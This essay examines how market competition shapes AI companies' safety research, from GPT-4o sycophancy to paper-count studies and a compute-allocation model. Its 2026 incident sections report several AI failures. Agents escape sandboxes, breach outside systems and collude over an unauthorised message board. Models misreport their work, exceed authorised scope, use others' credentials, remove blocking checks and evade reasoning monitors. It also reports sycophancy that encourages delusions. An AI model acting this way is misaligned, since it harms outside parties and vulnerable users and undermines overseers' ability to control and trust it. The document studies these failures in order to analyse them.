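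Daily return visits made the problem harder to spot, because a person driven by a delusion to talk to a chatbot for many hours a day looks like a very satisfied customer by that measure. OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people over a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, but it is a good reason not to treat use as evidence of benefit.

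OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent, but it would be less effective for someone who remains happy with a chatbot that encourages a false belief. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

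OpenAI also had early warnings about dependence on chatbots. In 2020 its safety and policy researchers examined Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and found users who had become emotionally dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to vulnerable people. She later said some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

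OpenAI eventually improved its protections after the April failure became public. In its review of the failure, it promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch. GPT-5, released in August 2025, pushed back more against delusions, and Stanford psychiatrists found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o had. The company also began searching for discussions of self-harm and introduced alerts for parents.

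In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let users choose friendlier personalities. OpenAI kept its new protections, but it was again trying to increase daily users, the measure that had made HH look like the best candidate.

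Product-relevant safety work therefore covers two groups of problems with different prospects of being fixed. OpenAI took days to fix the fault that annoyed its customers, because leaving it would have lost their goodwill, but months to deal with harm to people who kept using the product willingly. The difference had little to do with time horizon, since both problems existed in the same model at the same time.

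### Three incentives and their predictions

Delaney and colleagues offer a way to predict which problems companies will study. They judged each area of safety research by three commercial incentives:

1. Reputation: the research attracts customers and talented employees, or prevents an embarrassing accident.
2. Regulation: it helps the company comply with current or expected rules, though fear of liability can discourage some research.
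3. Usefulness: it makes the company's AI systems better at what customers want them to do.

The researchers counted 80 papers that either appeared on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI or had a first author who listed one of these companies as an affiliation. They assigned each paper to a single area, then used companies' incentives to predict how much effort companies would devote to each area.

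| Research area | Papers | Incentives in 2024 | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Strong, because chatbots become more helpful and less offensive | Remains high, mostly on methods like RLHF |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Mixed, with benefits for hiring and perhaps for compliance | Remains high |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Strong, because customers can use the system for riskier tasks | Remains high |
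| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Strong, because companies can show the results to regulators | Remains high |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Weak until real systems display it | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Strong, because false answers make a system less useful | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Weak, because the work is speculative and slow | Remains low |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Moderate, partly because of privacy law | Rises somewhat |
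| Model organisms: models given dangerous traits for study | 1 (1%) | Weak, because of bad publicity and possible liability | Remains low |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Weak, because it is hard to say who is to blame | Remains low |
| Control: preventing harm even from a misaligned model | 0 | Few reasons for or against | Rises if outsiders show that it works |

Several of these predictions have held up. By July 2026, Google DeepMind was building monitors for the AI agents it used internally, which is a form of control, and OpenAI had studied how well people could monitor its models' written reasoning. Research on interactions between AI agents was still scarce in early 2025. Anthropic kept training models with hidden objectives, but Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, reasoning that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue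 it despite the company's commercial incentives.

The prediction about honest AI is more doubtful. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that greater honesty would make AI systems more useful, and they knew that chatbots often agreed with their users. Their reasoning holds for invented legal citations, which no lawyer wants. But when OpenAI tested HH, users preferred the less honest version. The incentive to make AI systems useful depends on what customers choose, which is not always what is good for them.

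Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they may prefer tests that look strict and are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues warned that outside testers face a similar temptation if companies choose which testers to hire. Plenty of product-relevant research could therefore provide little protection.

### Who studies AI after its release?

Strauss and colleagues studied a larger sample and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the claim about competition. They argued that companies neglect the harms of AI systems already in use and concentrate on models they have not yet released. Their sample contained 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (the three in the earlier study plus Meta and Microsoft).

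A keyword search and a check by a language model reduced these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Another model used their titles and abstracts to sort them into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. The researchers divided credit among institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

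Company research on alignment and testing grew quickly over the period. Policy and the risks of released products received little attention throughout, and companies largely left the study of bias to universities. About 16 per cent of company papers and 12 per cent of university papers were on safety, so companies were not avoiding the subject as a whole.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with high-risk uses and problems. The percentages below, calculated from their figures, are shares of each group's total output.

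| Subject | Company papers | Share (%) | University papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6 | 28 | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6 | 53 | 1.5 |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5 | 53 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.4 |
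| Copyright | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their attention to factual and coding errors as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. Customers notice when a chatbot gets a fact or a line of code wrong, but the victims of misinformation are often people who never used the chatbot. The GPT-4o episode would lead one to expect this split, although eight or nine papers on a subject are very few to draw conclusions from.

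The overall comparison is weaker evidence against companies, because these subjects accounted for 4 per cent of company papers and only 6 per cent of university papers. Universities published little about released systems even though they had no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues plausibly attribute this to companies holding the conversation logs and incident reports that outsiders would need. If they are right, a company's reluctance to share data can keep a subject neglected outside the company too. But academic habits and funding might also be responsible, and counting papers cannot separate these causes.

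The search words also identified safety research only roughly. Only 26 per cent of the papers on medicine and 18 per cent of those on finance concerned safety or reliability, so the real share of published safety research on such uses may be below 4 per cent. On the other hand, the search would have missed any paper about emotional dependence that used none of the chosen words.

### Why the studies do not fit a simple version of the claim

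Interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found, while research on harms from released systems was rare in the later study by Strauss and colleagues. If competition simply favoured current products over future ones, companies should publish a great deal about the products they sell and very little about distant problems. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of present harms on commercial incentives, but also on a philosophy that directs attention to unlikely catastrophes caused by future AI. On their account, concern about the long term has helped to crowd out research on present harms.

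This probably goes too far. Pre-release research is not necessarily long-horizon, since a company may test a model one week and sell it the next. The alignment category in the later study also includes both research on deceptive models and methods that make chatbots more helpful, so its growth could come mainly from product development. The evidence shows that companies neglect some present harms, but not that their long-horizon research is thriving.

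The three incentives explain the pattern better than time horizon does. They favour work on human feedback and evaluations, but not research on how a chatbot affects lonely users, which may produce evidence for a lawsuit against the company. Strauss and colleagues think fear of liability is one reason companies keep their records private, and suggest legal protection for companies that share them.

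Some companies do publish unflattering findings about how their products behave after release. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Based on these figures, the problem appears to be concentrated in conversations where users cannot easily check the answer.

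### What a count of papers leaves out

The number of research papers is a poor measure of what companies spend on safety. Suppose 200 of a company's employees work on product safety and publish five papers a year, while 20 work on interpretability and publish ten. Interpretability then accounts for two-thirds of these papers but only 9 per cent of the staff. Counting papers also gives a short theoretical paper the same weight as one reporting an experiment that used thousands of processors.

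Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on content moderation and filtering in their sample, although companies widely use both to keep their products safe. Engineers who run a filter have little reason to write a paper about it. Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies were also doing more work on robustness than they published.

A drop in published papers can also reflect a change in publication rules rather than less research. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, while its AGI safety team was growing. Strauss and colleagues cite commercial secrecy and the lab's new role in developing Gemini as reasons. Microsoft and three of the universities also published less, which suggests that rivalry between companies was not the only cause.

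Gaps in the data can matter even more when a company publishes little. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their study after a bug in their code left out relevant papers. The later study appears to have missed the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised the study's citation total for OpenAI, 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

Even a complete count would not show whether anyone used the research. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users. Their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks, so the managers who decided to release HH had users' ratings but no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against those ratings.

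## The 2026 agent incidents: when alignment failures began to delay products

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model misreported its work and went beyond what users had authorised. Seventeen months earlier, the company had released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts. Between the two decisions, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

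The incidents gave companies an immediate reason to study such behaviour, much as Delaney and colleagues had predicted for power-seeking. Competition may now reward alignment research, because a company can't sell models that misbehave. Alternatively, companies may fix the failures they have seen but still neglect those that only more capable systems would produce.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it had switched off the usual safety guardrails because it expected the agents to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. The agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and then got into Hugging Face's systems.

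A METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with a much milder form of this problem in 2017, when systems exploited flaws in a reward model instead of doing the task. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its counts, because investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

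OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI's product safety work was effective where the company applied it. The weak point was the research environment, where OpenAI had removed those safeguards and relied on the sandbox.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reported that Claude's unintended actions also affected some US government websites and prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments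 for several weeks.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers, about 3 per cent of the 5,300 people it employed in September, to security, reliability and privacy. Taking them away from products had a commercial cost, and the transfer shows that Anthropic took the incidents seriously. But their new work mostly concerns current systems, so the transfer gives little evidence of whether research on future models gained any staff.

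### The delays at OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models close to release |
| 28 August | It starts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 3 September | It begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses training and testing of its most capable models after another escape |
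| 28 September | It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training without live internet access |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The September pause lasted 11 days, so the two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Neither stopped all of OpenAI's training, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale between them. Still, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. This is the best evidence that the incidents changed OpenAI's budget, but the article doesn't separate research on future systems from security repairs.

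In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. The escape did little direct harm, but it was alarming because OpenAI had already tightened those restrictions after July. The company had left some connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. Business Standard reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

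OpenAI then cut off internet access and had its models practise on stored copies of web pages. The company plans to restore access when its safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't said what safeguards would be enough. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

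### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Customers want that improvement, but training an agent to be more persistent makes it less obedient as well as more useful, unless it can also tell an ordinary fault from a limit that the user set on purpose. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, of which 90 are faults and 10 are limits. If it always pushes on, it breaks all ten limits,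 and if it always stops, it leaves 90 tasks undone because of ordinary faults.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying there is a trade-off for "anything regarding safety and alignment". Altman called the decision to shelve Astra normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI deserved credit for stopping the release and for being open about it.

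Altman's description fits the evidence well. An agent that lies about its work is a bad product, and even a company with no interest in superintelligence could refuse to sell it. The setback was also limited. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to start again. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade.

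Competition made even that delay uncomfortable for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced its decision, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Legal and political pressure could have led OpenAI to the same decision, so the decision doesn't establish that customers reward alignment.

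### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work such as spreadsheets and legal documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists token prices 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and reports that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional tasks at a twentieth of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

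The safety results were less impressive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of the system card, in which OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Recognising that it is being tested | More signs of it |
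| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading monitors in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted which requests it refuses |
| Safeguards around the model | More monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and stronger containment in training and testing |

OpenAI therefore released a model that was less open about obstacles than its predecessor, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how Astra reported its work. The new model may still be much better than Astra, since these comparisons are with the model already on sale. But OpenAI more clearly improved the protections around the model than the model's own behaviour.

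GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to customers after rating it High for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model can help build better AI. Mowshowitz argues that if scores on alignment tests only stay the same as models become more capable, alignment is falling behind, because more capable models pose a harder problem and are more likely to recognize a test. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how quickly the danger grows, which the tests don't measure.

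### How far a repaired failure generalises

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when given a very difficult or impossible task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without additional safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. On this measure, OpenAI solved the problem in less than two months.

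The UK's AI Security Institute got a different result when it tested models in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It recorded how often they attacked targets outside their task without being asked. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The new model's greater skill may explain part of the increase. Even so, a perfect score on OpenAI's test did not mean that the model would stay within its task elsewhere.

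On 9 September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an acknowledgement that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. For example, if an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no such failure. At the same rate, a thousand agents that each complete 100 tasks would produce about ten serious failures.

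OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of evidence that the company now collects. Staff often turn a known failure into a fixed test and run it on later models. They also monitor models during training and internal use. Finally, they give "auditor" agents a lot of compute to search for failures that nobody has seen, by changing a task, observing the response and trying again. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

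Models can also recognise fixed tests, a problem that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had encountered too. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored well on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank models, but its failure rate was a poor estimate of the failure rate in real use.

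The auditors come closer to long-horizon research than the fixed tests do, because they look for unknown failures. But they search only existing models, so they will not find a failure that requires abilities no current model has, such as a deception that neither people nor auditors can detect, however much compute OpenAI uses. This is why Burns and colleagues had to rely on an analogy.

### A safety case before training

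On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The company said it was working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them to justify operating dangerous equipment. An AI developer would have to make the argument for a training run before starting it, without knowing exactly what the trained model will be able to do.

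The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the three parts of the proposal:

1. **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards by cheating. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
2. **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the newest models, and fix what they find.
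3. **Monitoring.** A live system should detect dangerous actions, alert someone on duty and pause the run automatically. Developers should also keep records that agents can't alter.

Suppose agents try to leave the sandbox in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails in one attempt in 100, and monitors miss one escape in ten. An escape would then go unnoticed once in a million tasks, or about ten times in a run of ten million. However, an agent capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of the escapes, the same run would produce about 50 unnoticed escapes.

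Any such safety case therefore depends heavily on whether monitors still work against the most capable agents. In red-teaming results published in October, OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes, but no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is reassuring about the models OpenAI had at the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning, which suggests that OpenAI will have to show again for each new model that its monitors work, and that this may get harder.

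The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of models inside or outside the company. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced them, that models needed a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and that these requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a board committee. A rule of this kind would give alignment researchers more authority than an ordinary release review does, since missing evidence could stop a model before it existed. But OpenAI would be judging its own safety case, often a few days before a rival's launch.

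### Repairs, research and the price of waiting

Anthropic has published its own containment test, Siren. Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as a set of 26 sandboxes for testing whether agents try to escape when tempted, and what makes them more likely to try. The table sorts Siren and the other main measures by the kind of work they reward.

| Measure | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Patching software and training without the internet | Repair of observed failures |
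| A test modelled on the Hugging Face incident | Repair of observed failures |
| Anthropic's transfer of product engineers | Repair of current systems |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment work on faults that users would notice |
| Siren | Repair, and some research on why agents escape |
| Auditor agents | Research on unknown failures in existing models |
| Measuring how well people can monitor a model's reasoning | Research on future models |
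| Safety cases before training | Research on future models, if a weak case can stop a run |

Most of the measures that companies had clearly carried out by December were repairs. That is partly good sense, because a company whose agents are attacking other people's servers should deal with that first. OpenAI also said it relied on sandboxes during training because it could not yet fully rely on alignment. Better containment gives researchers time to find something more dependable, but it also lets a company keep training models whose behaviour it hasn't learned to control.

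Monitorability is the most useful measure for telling the two readings apart, because losing it would do the most harm with systems more capable than today's. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability, which the AI publication Transformer emphasised at the launch. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors even better in some tests, although monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI sold both of these harder-to-supervise models but held back the model whose faults would have bothered its users.

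The worked example of Projects A and B suggests why. If Project B's benefit arrived in year one instead of year six, the project would be worth $14.5 million to the company, slightly less than the $16.4 million from A. B would be worth more than A if the company also kept more than about 23 per cent of the benefit, instead of a fifth. Incidents like those of 2026 bring the benefit forward, because the danger has already arrived, and increase the company's share of it, because the company's own launches suffer. They don't change the value of research on a danger that is still six years away, which remains about $3 million to the company.

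This means alignment research is rewarded only when it addresses problems that have begun to appear in products, and only if the company refuses to release a model that falls short. A rival that releases such a model anyway can take the company's customers. On 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its own new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

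## Separate institutions and reserved compute

A company can protect long-horizon research from competition by moving it to a noncommercial institution, or by keeping it in-house and reserving compute for it.

### Institutions without a competing product

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that SSI would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and said this business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors provided $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more by April 2025.

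SSI had no customers to lose, but its investors will profit only if it builds something extremely valuable, preferably before anyone else does. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams in that position cut safety to win. SSI also had much less money than its competitors. The $3 billion it had raised by then is less than a fortieth of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026.

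In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might change its plan to go straight to superintelligence. He thought the plan might be impractical if it took a long time, and he saw value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually. A gradual release would give SSI products to sell, which would be compared with those of rivals, though neither of his reasons was customer demand. At the time of the interview, SSI had published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of its work was alignment research.

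The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund called the Alignment Project for researchers outside the leading companies. By February 2026 the fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole fund were split evenly, each project would get £450,000, enough to employ a few people for a year or two. Anthropic had more than 3,000 times as much cash as the fund.

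Grants of that size suit some long-horizon research well, such as mathematical work on the rules of debate, which requires time more than processors. Access to models is a bigger problem. The institute could test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a grant from its fund doesn't give a university researcher the same access. Anyone studying how Astra's design affects its written reasoning would need details that OpenAI keeps as trade secrets.

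The fund addresses the problem Nelson and Arrow described, because its donors pay for results that no single company could profit from. OpenAI's donation also shows that a company will sometimes support such work while competing hard. But OpenAI gave money rather than compute, and it can decline to give again.

### Proposals to protect compute or time

Long-horizon research inside a company has better access to models but must compete for compute every quarter. In its share prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says demand has usually exceeded supply. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes this passage and reviews several proposals to set part of the allocation in advance.

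The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, has proposed minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for serving customers. The customer minimum would also limit capability research, since compute used to serve customers can't be used to train a stronger model at the same time. The proposal would also limit the model a company may use for research and cap the risk the company takes each month. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

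Amodei has concentrated on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that AI progress should slow down enough for safety to keep up, and that companies should spend the extra time on safety research. A second essay on 30 November proposed five rules for American legislation, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports:

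1. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Regulators could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

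Anthropic delayed training for six weeks to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it plans to try a shorter waiting period of 14 days. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. These are real sacrifices for a company with eager customers. But the staff moves cover both long-horizon research and the protection of current systems, and none of the five rules reserves staff or compute for either.

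Amodei opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the opposing view of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. For long-horizon research, the main difficulty with Amodei's approach is that a delay helps only if someone uses it well, and a company could spend 60 days preparing the next training run.

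He also described how competition might help. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Compute reserves could spread this way if researchers refused to work without them. But candidates can respond only to what they see, and they can see a company's announcement of a reserve much more easily than its budget.

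### A model of who should pay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At the start, an AI company gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. If it keeps those shares, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

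Let *x* be the share for capability research and *K* the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 at the speed

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here φ(*F*) grows tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by 29 per cent and postpones the end of the period by 4.1 months.

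Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*. If *s* is its share of compute, then

d*S*/d*t* = σ × (½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 0.05))

In the baseline, σ is about 0.086 a month. At the starting share of compute (*s* = 5 per cent), half of the learning comes from watching the company's products and needs no dedicated compute. Raising *s* to 14.8 per cent almost triples the dedicated compute but speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

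The danger at any moment is

(*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*) × e^(−*S*)

The first term is the risk the company runs each month at a given level of capability, and the second is the risk from each increase in capability. Slower progress means more months of the first risk but leaves the total of the second unchanged. Knowledge reduces both, and each additional 0.69 of *S* halves all later danger. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

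Customers' benefit grows with the square root of the service they receive, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 per cent reduces their compute by 22 per cent but its value to them by only 11.5 per cent. Gan uses that loss of value, equal to about two months of average service, as the baseline limit on what customers can be asked to give up. The table compares ways of using this allowance.

| Rule | Share for safety research | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
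|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% throughout | 75.0 |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7 |
| Customers pay, two stages | 25.8%, then 5% once capability has risen 30% of the way | 52.1 |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0 |

If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14 per cent. The rule roughly halves the accumulated danger, *H*, in both cases, from 0.29 to 0.15 here and from 1.39 to 0.71 in the other. The size of the remaining risk therefore depends almost entirely on the starting risk Gan assumed.

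Using reserved compute early works well because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all the danger that follows, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. Gan calculates that waiting could be better only if the productivity of safety research rose more than threefold over the period. Some research might meet that condition, such as Christiano's work on debate, which wasn't possible until models were larger.

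### When customers are the cheaper source

Taking compute from capability research removes about 25 per cent more danger than taking the same amount from customers, because knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, after which the company can give customers the compute it no longer needs for capability research. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use.

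If customers could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 per cent at the end of the period. They would then lose more from delay than from giving up compute themselves, so the compute should come from them. If they could never use more than 45 per cent, delay would only make them wait longer for better models, and capability research should give up compute as well. The answer changes when the most they can use is 63.5 per cent. This compares customers' total losses under each choice, and doesn't show which one a profit-seeking company would prefer.

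Gan's own tests show that the answer is sensitive to its assumptions. The next table assumes that customers could use all the compute released at the end, which favours taking compute from customers during the period. Even so, each change in the last column is enough to make capability research the cheaper source.

| Assumption | Baseline | Change that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for capability research | 50% | More than 64% |
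| Fall in research speed when its compute is halved | 29% | Less than about 19% |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Nine-tenths |
| Value that customers put on service | Square root of its quantity | Fourth root of its quantity |
| Value that customers may lose | 11.5% | More than about 30% |

The first change may already have happened. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, compared with at least 62 per cent in 2025. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64 per cent. But based on these accounts, Gan's model points towards slowing capability research, although the baseline points towards customers.

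Gan took the 75 per cent catastrophe figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, along with the judgement that a more cautious regime would lower it to 40 per cent. He treated that regime as a 12-month pause and chose σ to produce the same fall. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and cannot provide evidence that it does. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the constant 14.8 per cent share would speed up learning by about 7 per cent instead of 36.

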